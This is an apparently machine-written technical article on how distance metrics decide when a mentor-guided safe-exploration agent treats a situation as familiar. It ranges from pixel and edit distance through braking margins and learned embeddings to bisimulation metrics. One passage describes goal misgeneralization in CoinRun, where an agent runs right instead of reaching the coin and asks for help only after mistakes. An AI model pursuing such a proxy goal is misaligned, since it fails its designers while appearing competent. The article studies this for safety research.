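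Across a standard image database, pixel error has a rank correlation of 0.69 with viewers' ratings. This is a fairer test than comparing distorted versions with equal pixel error, where the error picked the version viewers preferred only 51.1% of the time. That result is almost inevitable, because equal errors give no basis for choosing between the two versions. The correlation shows that pixel error tracks visible damage, but not closely enough to separate a change of light from a loss of detail.

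Other recent papers describe the same weaknesses. *ChatVis* (2025), a paper on scientific visualization software, notes that two images can look alike to people but score badly on pixel-wise measures because they are slightly misaligned or have slightly different colours. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) reports that searches for the nearest image in pixel space often fail under even minor noise. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that a small error on a traffic light or the edge of a lesion may matter much more than a larger error in a flat background. Mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by the number of pixels, does not reflect this difference in importance.

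Even a distance metric that matched people's judgments of similarity would not measure differences in risk. People might well call two photographs of a street almost identical even though only one contains a distant pedestrian.

Research on out-of-distribution detection has terms for both kinds of change. *COOkeD* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the appearance of known kinds of object, for example because of lighting or style, and semantic shift as the arrival of new kinds of object. A detector is supposed to ignore covariate shift and flag semantic shift. New objects are hardest to detect in pictures that otherwise look like the familiar ones.

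One experiment in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines the two difficulties. All the familiar objects have a changed appearance, and the unfamiliar ones come from ordinary photographs. The experiment measures AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and the paper's new method scored 0.80. These detectors use trained networks, so raw pixel distance is unlikely to do better.

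### One character in a command

For text, the counterpart of pixel distance is edit distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is a metric, and Plaut and colleagues note that their model could use any metric space instead of lists of numbers.

Suppose an agent decides whether to run or block commands that arrive from other software. The mentor has allowed `rm -rf /home/anna/old`, which deletes a folder of old files. The next command is `rm -rf /home/anna /old`. The extra space splits the path in two, so the command now deletes Anna's entire home folder, and without a backup the loss is permanent. The edit distance between the two commands is 1. The command `rm --recursive --force /home/anna/old` does the same thing as the one the mentor allowed, but its edit distance from that command is 16.

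Edit distances are whole numbers, so choosing a radius is much like choosing one for the discrete metric. If the radius is below 1, only identical commands count as familiar, and if it is 1 or more, every command that differs by one character does too. The bound is no more useful, because if running the second command is almost certain to cause a catastrophe and blocking it is safe, L must be close to 1, and the bound then rules out almost nothing.

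### Far away but already settled

An experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) shows that distance can mislead even when an observation consists of just two numbers and both affect the answer. The task was to learn the function sin(x² + y²) from 1,200 points in a quarter-ring around the origin, with radii from 1 to 2.2. The test points came from the same quarter, at radii from 2.2 to 4.

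The value of this function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π, or about 6.28. The training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. A question at u = 8 has the same answer as one at u = 1.72, which is within that range. By this test, the training data and the repeating pattern together determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant questions.

A detector based on the distance to the nearest training point abstained on all of them. Questions with determined answers were farther from the nearest training point on average (1.16) than questions with undetermined answers (0.82). As a signal that an answer was undetermined, distance had an AUC of 0.69 in the wrong direction. Disagreement among six neural networks, another common warning sign, did almost as badly, at 0.67.

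This is because the determined questions lie in bands. In the band just outside the training region, the function's argument takes new values, so the questions are undetermined. A wider band follows in which the argument repeats the training range, and then there is one more band of each kind. A slightly larger familiarity radius would therefore admit undetermined questions first. Across the first band, the function rises from −0.99 at the edge of the training region to 0.46 at a distance of 0.4 beyond it.

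The experiment favors its conclusion because Rocha and colleagues chose a repeating function, and nobody can recognize a question as determined without first finding the pattern. Their own program found it by searching through formulas, then answered the determined questions with an error of about 10^−16. The main drawback of the distance rule here would be that an agent asks its mentor unnecessary questions. The result doesn't contradict the safety proof, which makes no assumptions about long distances.

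### Identical observations with different risks

In all these cases, the observation contains the relevant information, but the distance gives it the wrong weight. Sometimes the information is missing altogether. Suppose two patients have identical records, but one has a penicillin allergy that the record doesn't mention. The agent sees only the records, so any distance it computes between the patients is zero, whatever the units, weights or encoding. Even if this distance is a metric on records, it isn't a metric on patients, because two different patients can be at distance zero.

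Whether the guarantee holds depends on what the mentor sees. If the mentor also sees only the record, they prescribe the same drug to both patients, and an agent that copies them has no regret. The allergic patient is in danger, but no more than under the mentor's care. The 2025 model by Plaut and colleagues allows hidden facts of this kind because its payoff function can vary from step to step, so the same action on the same input can be safe at one step and fatal at another. Local generalization must still hold at every step, whatever the hidden facts are.

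A mentor who asks the patient about allergies doesn't fit the model, which defines the mentor's policy as a function from the agent's input to an action. Depending on the patient's answer, this mentor takes two different actions on the same input. Asking the mentor more often doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may store two cases at distance zero, one with penicillin and one with another drug. The safety check uses only cases in which the mentor took the proposed action, so it approves either drug.

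Suppose 1% of patients with this record are allergic, and penicillin gives an allergic patient a 20% chance of a fatal reaction that the other drug would avoid. An agent that always prescribes penicillin loses 0.002 per patient compared with the better-informed mentor. Over 1,000 such patients, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 13.5% of the mentor's. The loss per patient does not shrink as the run gets longer, so total regret grows in proportion to T instead of going to zero.

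The designers can fix this by giving the agent the missing information. They can add a field for allergies, or have the mentor report whatever they noticed outside the record. Sometimes including earlier observations is enough. Several pictures in a row show whether a pedestrian is standing or walking, which a single picture doesn't, but they also have several times as many dimensions.

### Faults that a single observation does not show

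A car's camera and speedometer can give the same readings on ice as on a dry road until someone brakes. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests whether detectors pick up such changes. "Irreversibility" here refers to a statistical comparison of how well models predict a step forwards and backwards in time, not to irreparable damage.

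They ran fifteen detectors on six simulated control tasks, with ten separately trained agents per task. Each detector learned what is normal from 30 fault-free runs. In each test run, a fault began a third of the way through, and they compared the detector's score at each later moment with its score at the same moment of a fault-free twin run. They needed the twin because many detectors' scores drift during normal runs, which can look like successful detection. They fixed the severity of the faults before testing any detector.

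One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation is from the average normal observation, adjusting for how much the readings usually vary and how they correlate. Another scored each observation by the prediction error of a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The table gives each detector's AUC for faults in how the simulated world responds to actions, and for delayed observations. The task in LunarLander is to land a spacecraft, the task in Acrobot is to swing up a two-part pendulum, and Breakout is a simple video game.

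| Fault | Task | Distance on observations | Forward-model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every movement becomes larger | LunarLander | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| | Acrobot | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| | Breakout | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Movements gradually become larger | LunarLander | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| | Acrobot | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| | Breakout | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Movements shrink after one particular action | Acrobot | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| | Breakout | 0.42 | 0.61 |
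| Observations arrive several steps late | LunarLander | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| | Breakout | 0.48 | 0.49 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, distance did little better than guessing, because each observation still looked normal by itself. Distance and forward-model error performed about equally on the first two faults in Breakout, probably because the simulated fault there acts on the observations themselves. Distance was much more useful when a fault corrupted the readings directly. On four faults testable in every task, three of them in the readings, distance averaged 0.83 and forward-model error averaged 0.91. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, also found that corrupted observations were easy to detect in LunarLander and that a group of forward models was strongest on changed dynamics.

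The mentor-based agent measures the distance to the nearest relevant case, not to an average. The closest equivalent among the fifteen detectors scores an observation by how densely normal observations surround it. For larger and gradually growing movements in LunarLander and Acrobot, that detector reached only 0.54 to 0.60.

The best detector overall averaged 0.96 on the four shared faults. It combined a forward model with one that runs backwards in time, but a version with only the forward model did about equally well. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version, and credit the good results to taking the action into account, adjusting for normal drift and averaging scores over 20 steps.

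Forward-model error cannot simply replace distance in the mentor-based algorithm, because the algorithm has to decide whether to ask the mentor before it acts, and the error is available only after the agent has acted and seen the result. On the shared faults, forward-model error raised the alarm about 12 steps after the fault began, compared with 53 for distance, but even 12 steps may be too late for a car braking on ice.

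## Distance between physical states

Many of the problems with raw observations disappear if the agent compares physical quantities such as position and speed. When the sun comes out, every pixel changes but the car is still in the same place. Physical states also take fewer numbers to describe. A car on a flat road needs four (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), while the camera picture has 10,000 pixels. For a million steps, the 2026 radius formula gives about 0.06 in four dimensions, compared with almost 1 for the picture. Small differences in physical state also often lead to small differences in outcome. For example, a car that starts braking 10 cm later normally stops 10 cm further on.

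The exceptions matter most near a hazard, where two states can be close in metres and metres per second but very different in risk.

### Speed, walls and direction

A metric that combines position and speed must set how many metres of position count as much as 1 m/s of speed. One way to set this is by stopping distance. If a car can brake at 8 m/s², going from 20 to 21 m/s adds about 2.6 m to its stopping distance, so a difference of 1 m/s should count as much as 2.6 m. But going from 5 to 6 m/s adds only about 0.7 m. An agent that uses the larger weight asks needless questions in slow traffic, and one that uses the smaller weight treats two fast cars as more alike than they are.

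Straight-line distance also ignores walls. Suppose a warehouse robot is in a corridor, and the top of a staircase is 0.4 m away on the other side of a thin wall. If the mentor drove forward in the corridor and the familiarity radius is half a metre, the robot will drive forward at the top of the stairs without asking. Measuring distance by the shortest drivable route would separate the two positions properly, and this is a metric as long as every route works in both directions. However, it requires a map, and it doesn't help if the corridor itself ends in a staircase.

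Headings of 1° and 359° are almost the same, though the numbers are far apart. Designers can easily fix this by using the sine and cosine of the angle. A metric must also be symmetric, so the distance from the top of a slope to the bottom has to equal the distance from the bottom to the top, even if a rover can drive down the slope but not climb it.

### A car braking towards a wall

Suppose a car is 25 m from a wall and brakes at a constant 8 m/s². Constant braking at a rate a reduces the square of the speed by 2a for every metre travelled. A car with initial speed v therefore reaches a wall d metres away with a squared speed of v² − 2ad. If this number is positive, the impact speed is

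√(v² − 2ad).

Here 2ad is 400. At 20 m/s, the square of the speed is also 400, so the car stops just as it reaches the wall. At 20.5 m/s, the square is 420.25, which exceeds 2ad by 20.25, so the car hits the wall at √20.25 = 4.5 m/s. Starting 0.5 m/s faster raises the speed at the wall from 0 to 4.5 m/s.

| Initial speed (m/s) | Excess over 20 m/s | Impact speed (m/s) | Impact speed divided by excess |
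|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 20.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 20.01 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 63 |
| 20.001 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 200 |

The impact speed is continuous, because it shrinks to zero as the initial speed approaches 20 m/s from above. But the ratio in the last column grows without limit. The slope of the impact speed is v/√(v² − 2ad), and just above 20 m/s the numerator is about 20 while the denominator is close to zero. The impact speed therefore has no Lipschitz constant. The same happens with distance: a car at 20 m/s that starts braking 1 cm too late hits the wall at 0.4 m/s.

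Suppose a mentor brakes at 20 m/s but swerves into an empty lane at 20.5 m/s. An agent that has stored the first case and has a familiarity radius of 0.6 m/s will also brake at 20.5 m/s and hit the wall.

Whether this breaks the guarantee depends on how dangerous slow impacts are, because local generalization constrains differences in the probability of catastrophe, not in impact speed. If the probability is proportional to impact speed, it has the same infinite slope. (Near the limit, the impact speed is roughly the square root of 40 times the excess, so a square-root power metric would restore the Lipschitz condition but raise the dimension.) If the probability is proportional to the crash's energy, and therefore to the square of the impact speed, the slope stays finite. At 0.001 per unit of squared speed, an L of about 0.04 per m/s is enough near the limit. If any contact is catastrophic,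 the probability jumps at 20 m/s.

### The braking margin

A better coordinate for this hazard is the braking margin,

b = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. A car with a margin of 3 m stops 3 m short of the wall. At 25 m and 20 m/s the margin is zero, and at 20.5 m/s it is −1.27 m. It is also zero for a car 6.25 m from the wall at 10 m/s. In terms of distance and speed, the boundary between stopping and crashing is a curve, but in terms of the margin it is the single point zero. The formula also settles the exchange rate between metres and metres per second, which varies with speed as it should.

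The impact speed is still infinitely steep at b = 0 in this coordinate, since it equals √(−2ab) when b is negative. The margin itself changes gently, by one metre per metre of distance and by v/a metres per m/s of speed, which is at most 3.75 for speeds up to 30 m/s. The safe-set expansion rule can therefore use the margin as its measure of safety, with zero as the limit. A designer can often choose between measuring how bad the outcome is and measuring how much room is left, and the second measure can be smooth where the first is not.

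But someone has to know the physics to write the formula. A car with a calculated margin of zero hits the wall at 3.2 m/s if the road is slightly slippery and the car brakes at 7.8 instead of 8 m/s². It hits at 5.7 m/s if the brakes take a tenth of a second to respond, and at 18.7 m/s on ice that limits braking to 1 m/s².

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that is given a model of the car's motion and learns only where the obstacles are. It fits a Gaussian process to noisy measurements of a safety function over the map, so it generalizes over position alone. The motion model accounts for speed, heading and turning radius. In the car simulations, every plan must end with the car at rest inside the area already certified as safe, so the car never drives too fast to stop within that area.

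In three simulated environments, the car navigated around unknown obstacles without a violation. Planning took up to 0.26 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel about 5 m. The obstacles favoured the method because Prajapat and colleagues generated them by sampling functions from a Gaussian process, which made them as smooth as the algorithm assumed.

### Slopes on Mars

Position works well as a basis for similarity in the SafeMDP experiment, which used real terrain. Turchetta and colleagues took elevation data at one-metre resolution and divided a 120 by 70 m area into one-metre squares. Their simulated rover could move one square up, down, left or right. It started on fairly flat ground. One corner of the area had a hill it couldn't climb, and another had a crater it couldn't leave.

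Safety depended on the height difference between neighbouring squares. The rover's 30° limit corresponds to a rise of 0.58 m per square. To leave room for error, the algorithm allowed a rise of only 0.47 m, or 25°. The rover could go down some slopes that it couldn't go up, so safety also had to depend on the direction of travel. The model therefore included an artificial state for each move, such as "going north from this square", with its own safety value.

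The rover modelled terrain height as a Gaussian process. The process's kernel, the function that sets how strongly the heights of two places are expected to correlate, was a standard type called Matérn 5/2. It depends only on the straight-line distance between the places, with a lengthscale of 14.5 m. The correlation is 0.996 at a distance of 1 m, 0.52 at 14.5 m and 0.01 at 50 m. With the chosen standard deviation of 10 m for height, the typical difference between neighbouring squares is about 0.9 m before any measurement. This is nearly twice the allowed rise, so the rover has to measure heights nearby before it can certify a move.

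Each version of the algorithm ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe move.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| No check that the rover can return | Soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target |
| No safety limit | Crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
| No preference for measurements that could enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
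| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

These comparisons show that the rover needed both the safety limit and the check on returning. They don't test the choice of distance, because every version used the same one. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration, and they used a fixed margin of error that was less cautious than their theorem requires. A smooth model is plausible for ground whose height is known only metre by metre, but it would miss a sharp rock narrower than a square.

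### Similar places or similar surroundings

Distance between physical states is harder to define on streets than on Martian hills. A car may have the same position, speed and heading on two mornings, but have a child in front of it on only one of them. If the states describe only the car, the distance between them is zero.

*Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) criticizes earlier safe exploration methods for assuming that safety varies smoothly across the map, when in driving it changes steeply with the presence of vehicles and pedestrians. Its algorithm, SPO-LF, compares places by what the agent's sensors detect there instead of by where they are on the map.

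Each state s has a feature vector φ(s), a list of sensor readings. The agent can read the features of every state within sensor range, but can measure safety only where it stands, and only with noise. SPO-LF assumes that safety has the form

g(s) = μ(φ(s)·θ),

where θ is an unknown list of weights and μ is a known increasing function. It estimates θ from the measurements and uses the estimate to predict the safety of places that the agent can see but hasn't visited. The margin of error is small for combinations of features like those already measured, and large for new ones. For example, an agent that has measured safety only on dry roads gets a wide margin for a wet one. The rule for entering a state is the same as in SafeMDP, except that the agent never enters one that its sensors haven't yet covered.

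The agent visits only safe states, with a probability that the user can choose. The proof requires a correct formula for safety, a safe starting set, well-behaved noise, moves whose results the agent knows in advance, and enough initial data to cover all the features.

This removes the Lipschitz assumption for position but not for features, though Wachi and colleagues describe it as getting rid of the assumption. Since the slope of μ is bounded, the difference in safety between two states is at most that bound times the length of θ times the distance between their feature vectors. Safety can therefore jump from one square to the next only if the features jump too. SPO-LF replaces a metric in which the hazard is discontinuous with one in which, if the formula is right, it is smooth.

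Their first experiment compared the two kinds of similarity directly. It used a 25 by 25 grid in MiniGrid, a simple simulated grid world. Each square had five random features, and a linear formula with random weights determined its safety and reward. The agent could see the features in a 7 by 7 area in front of it and started with ten safety measurements. The experimenters ran each method 100 times.

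SPO-LF and a Gaussian process that used the features both came close to the best possible reward, but a Gaussian process that used position did not. None of the three methods took any unsafe actions, compared with an average of 3.4 for a learner that ignored safety and 49 for random moves. Measuring similarity by position instead of features therefore lowered the agent's reward but did not lead to unsafe actions. The feature-based Gaussian process's good result suggests that the features mattered more than the particular formula in SPO-LF.

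However, the design strongly favoured features. Each square's features were random, so the safety of one square gave no information about the safety of its neighbours, and a method based on position had nothing to learn from. On real terrain, where neighbouring places resemble each other, the gap would probably be smaller. SPO-LF also ran faster than the methods based on Gaussian processes, which didn't finish in a reasonable time on a 150 by 150 grid.

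The second experiment used Safety-Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The features were laser rangefinder readings in 16 directions, and μ was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can represent a steep but continuous change from dangerous to safe. SPO-LF divided the space into 50 by 50 squares and started with 40 measurements from a practice environment with one goal and one hazard. Over 200 runs it took no unsafe actions and earned about as much reward as three deep learning methods, all of which made mistakes while learning. None of the three is designed to guarantee safety at every step, so the comparison tests the whole algorithm rather than its similarity measure. Wachi and colleagues consider SPO-LF far from practical for real applications with continuous states and actions.

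### Distances measured from the object

A sensor reading of "obstacle 2 m ahead" means much the same wherever the robot is. Three papers from 2026 build on this idea by measuring position relative to the things the robot might hit or knock over.

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider a robot arm that must push past containers on a table without tipping any too far. The containers look identical but have different weights and centres of mass. Each push moves them, so anything the robot has learned about safe positions on the table soon goes out of date. The algorithm therefore fits a separate Gaussian process for each container, using the robot's position relative to that container, and always acts on the worst prediction.

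Tilt is a poor measure of safety here because it stays at zero until the robot touches the container. Shinde and colleagues add a second term that rises from near zero at a distance to 5 at contact, so the cost changes gradually as the arm approaches. They set the cost limit at 23, which allows a tilt of 18° at contact. They also assume Lipschitz continuity only for costs within the limit. This is a much weaker assumption than Lipschitz continuity everywhere, which would have to hold even after the container passes its tipping point and falls over whatever the robot does next.

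In 55 simulated trials, the algorithm exceeded the limit in 3.64% or 0% of cases, depending on how much random movement it allowed for. A version that ignored random movement exceeded it in 50.9%. Both versions used positions relative to the containers, so the difference is due to the allowance for randomness. The algorithm also worked in two set-ups with a real arm and weighted crisp tubes. The algorithm ignores collisions between containers, and it depends on a good choice of lengthscale, because one that is too long makes the robot rely on measurements too far from where it took them.

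Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) include those collisions in *Learning to Nudge*. They train a neural network in simulation to predict whether a movement is safe for a given bottle. Its inputs are the robot's position relative to the bottle and the bottle's recent movements, which help it account for things a single observation doesn't reveal, such as friction or another bottle blocking the way. The robot applies the same network to every bottle and bases its action on the lowest safety score.

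Jin and colleagues trained the network with four bottles and tested it with up to 40. With four or ten bottles, none tilted past the 15° limit. Some runs with 20 and 40 bottles failed, and the largest tilt in those runs averaged 17.65° with 20 bottles and 18.88° with 40. A robot that drove straight towards its goal produced averages of 46° to 68°. The network's small excesses would still matter a great deal if bottles fell at 16°. The safety argument requires a buffer at least as large as the error in the learned model times a Lipschitz constant. The researchers instead chose the buffer by hand, and the smaller of the two values they tried was less safe.

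The simplest coordinate for hazards the robot must not touch is the distance to the nearest obstacle. By the triangle inequality, this distance changes by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves, whatever the obstacle's shape. L is therefore 1, and nobody has to estimate it.

*Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) gives a minimum-distance guarantee for robots whose scans detect only scattered points on each obstacle. In its simulations, a reference point on the front of the robot has to stay at least 0.45 m from every obstacle. The scanned points may miss parts of an obstacle's edge by up to 0.28 m. The robot uses each scan for up to 0.84 seconds, during which an obstacle moving at 0.19 m/s can travel another 0.16 m. With a small allowance for smoothing, the reference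 point therefore has to stay at least 0.90 m from the scanned points. The robot always kept the required distance from both static and moving obstacles.

Distance to an obstacle leaves out speed, which was the difficulty for the braking car. The simulated robot avoids the problem because it moves at no more than 1 m/s and can change its speed instantly. For other machines, the proof assumes that the controller can always find an action that keeps the required distance. A car travelling at 20.5 m/s, 25 m from a wall, has no such action if it can't swerve. The proof also assumes that the scans cover the edges of all obstacles, which Zarabini and colleagues arrange with a simulated overhead camera. This assumption can fail for a car, because its own camera can't see a pedestrian behind a parked van.

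## Distance in learned embeddings

Physical coordinates work well if somebody knows which quantities matter and can measure them. Nobody can list those quantities for every street scene or medical record, so engineers often train a neural network to produce the coordinates. The network's output is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the agent compares situations by the distance between their embeddings.

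Training determines these distances indirectly, by adjusting the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs the training task. The network has to keep inputs that need different outputs far enough apart for its later layers to distinguish them, but when inputs need the same output, the loss is the same whether the network separates them or puts them at a single point.

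### Safe and fatal situations at the same point

Suppose a network learns to predict how a human mentor steers. On a straight road, the mentor holds the wheel still on both dry asphalt and ice, so the network can give both roads the same embedding without increasing its loss. An agent that uses this embedding has a stored case in which the mentor braked late on a dry road. When the agent proposes to brake late on ice, the distance to that case is almost zero, so it doesn't ask the mentor. If the two embeddings are 0.001 apart and braking late on ice lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5, the Lipschitz constant L must be at least 500, and if the embeddings are identical, no finite L is large enough.

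Adding braking to the training task may not help much, because ice is rare. If one training picture in 100,000 shows ice, and the network's error on it is 1,000 times its average error elsewhere, ice accounts for only about 1% of the loss.

Researchers call this fault feature collapse. In the form that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes, the network maps inputs unlike its training data to the same places as familiar inputs. Accuracy tests don't reveal the collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) shows this on a toy problem with two classes of points, where a network with collapsed features classified the test data as well as one without them.

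An embedding can also have the opposite fault and separate situations that do not differ in risk. A network trained to recognize the time of day would put the same street at noon and at dusk far apart, so the agent would ask the mentor about it twice. This only wastes the mentor's time, whereas collapse breaks the guarantee. One embedding can have both faults, and then, as with pixel distance, no familiarity radius works well.

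### Agents that ask too late

A well-known case of collapse comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game described in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The designer wants the agent to reach a coin, but in training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent can learn to run to the right instead, and it still does so competently when the coin is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

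Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, tested in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) whether such an agent does better if it can ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved performance, but the methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked for it only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, two levels that differ only in the coin's position would be at distance zero, and no rule based on that distance could tell them apart. A late request can still rescue a game of CoinRun, but it is useless after a catastrophe.

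A later study, *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025), trained a separate network to trigger requests for help from a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. The separate network received several measures of the model's uncertainty about each piece of its planned movement. When trained on individual steps that people had labelled as needing help, it triggered a request at 47% of the steps in failed attempts and 5% of those in successful ones. When trained only on the outcomes of whole attempts, the figures were 10.5% and 0.8%.

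The step-by-step labels helped because they trained the network directly to recognize trouble. They also required many recorded failures, which are easy to collect when the failure is a robot dropping a carrot. Examples of irreparable errors would have to come from simulation or from accidents that happened to others.

### Distance defined by consequences

Instead of hoping that a training task produces suitable distances, one can define distance by what happens next. Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of computer processes, treats two states as equivalent if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to equivalent states. This is very strict, because a tiny error in one estimated probability makes equivalent states look different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published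 in 2004, turned the idea into a distance that changes gradually. In the form that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses, the definition is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. W is the Kantorovich or earth mover's distance between the two distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance, where the distance from state u to state v is d(u, v). If both next states are certain, W is the distance between them.

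The definition is recursive, since d appears on both sides. The calculation starts from nothing and works backwards from differences in reward:

1. Set all distances to zero.
2. Put these distances into the right-hand side. States with different immediate rewards are now apart.
3. Put the new distances into the right-hand side and repeat. Each round carries the differences one step further back in time.

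Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the distances settle on a unique answer.

Suppose a robot drives forward in one of two corridors that look the same, one ending in a hall and the other in a staircase. Falling earns a reward of −1 and everything else earns 0. After one round, the last position before the stairs is at distance 1 from the matching position before the hall. After two rounds, the positions one step earlier are at distance γ, and the positions k steps earlier eventually reach distance γ^k.

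| Steps before the last position | Distance if γ = 0.9 | Distance if γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 |

The metric thus separates the corridors well before the robot reaches the stairs, although they look identical. Two corridors with different wallpaper and the same hall at the end are at distance zero. (Strictly speaking, this makes d a pseudometric, because different situations can be at distance zero.)

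Ferns and colleagues proved that the optimal value function V*, the expected discounted reward from each state under the best policy, is Lipschitz in this metric. In the form above, the constant is 1:

|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

The proof compares the rounds of the calculation with those of value iteration, the standard way to compute V*, which also starts from zero and accounts for one more future step in each round. Suppose that after some round the values of any two states differ by at most their current distance. In the next round, the value of an action differs between the two states by at most the difference in reward plus γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. The difference in expected value can't exceed W, because moving probability from u to v changes the expected value by at most d(u, v) per unit moved. The new values therefore differ by at most the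 new distance, so the inequality holds after every round.

For the mentor-based agent, suppose r(s, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the present step. The reward term in the metric's definition is then enough to make this probability Lipschitz with L = 1, however abruptly it changes with distance in metres or pixels. If the mentor is optimal, local generalization follows with L = 2.

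Discounting suits permanent harm poorly, since a fatal fall 50 steps away is as bad as an imminent one. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, remove discounting by redefining the metric as a game. One player picks one of the two states and an action to expose a difference, and the other picks the closest match available in the other state. The distance is the total difference in reward when both play optimally. It can be infinite if differences keep recurring. But if the only reward is −1 for a catastrophe, the run from each state can incur it only once, so the distance is at most 2. Their bound on total reward then means that two states 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.01 in the best achievable probability of avoiding catastrophe forever.

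### Hazards missing from the data

Computing this metric requires knowing the rewards and transitions, including which actions lead to the stairs. Ferns and colleagues assume the whole process is known and illustrate their metric on a grid of 25 squares. An agent with that knowledge could plan around the stairs and would have little need of a mentor. The circularity is even plainer in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021), which considers a metric that takes the largest difference, over all actions, between two states' optimal action values. These values are Lipschitz under the metric by construction, but the agent has to know them before it can measure any distance.

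An agent without this knowledge can try to learn the metric from experience. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It takes pairs of recorded steps and adjusts the network so that the distance between their current embeddings approaches the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next embeddings. In a highway simulation, the method learned to ignore clouds, weather and time of day, which make pixel distance unreliable.

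DBC leaves out the maximum over actions, which takes too much computation for images, and compares only what happens under the agent's current policy. This is a serious omission for safety. If the policy always drives straight across a bridge, a bridge with a guardrail and one without have the same rewards and successors, so the distance between them is zero and cannot help check whether a proposed swerve is safe.

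A hazard that the agent has never sampled contributes no difference in reward, so the data provide no signal for separating the fatal state from a safe one. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, proved that under a fixed policy no two states can be farther apart than the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. If all rewards under the policy are equal, every distance is zero, regardless of what lies beyond the policy's usual path. They also showed that with deterministic transitions the average distance equals the average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.9 and one state out of 100,000 carries a penalty of 1, the average distance is about 0.0002.

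The problem appeared when Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong cut the range of angles that earned a reward in a pole-balancing task to 1% of the usual range. DBC struggled, while the same learning algorithm without a bisimulation metric solved the task. They improved DBC by limiting the size of the embeddings and by rewarding the agent for reaching states that it predicted badly. The second remedy is unsuitable for an agent that must avoid catastrophe, because it draws the agent to the states it knows least about. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information that seems irrelevant could lead to unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios.

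Zero training error doesn't show that the learned distances are right. In *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) consider two recorded steps, both with reward 0, after which the records end. The network can put the two starting states at any distance C, as long as it puts the next states at C/γ. The training error is then zero, because C equals the reward difference of 0 plus γ × C/γ, although the true distance may be zero. The network can also underestimate distances, which is dangerous. If one of the next states is the edge of a staircase and the other is a hall, the network can set both distances to zero and still fit the records with zero error.

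Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, still treat the collapse of embeddings under rare rewards as an open problem. They replace actual rewards with random samples from a learned predictor. Two samples almost always differ, so the distances stay above zero. This helped their agents explore simulated mazes and robot tasks. But if the predictor is equally uncertain everywhere, the random noise adds the same expected difference to every pair of states, safe or fatal. This keeps the embedding from shrinking to a point but adds no information about hazards the agent has not encountered.

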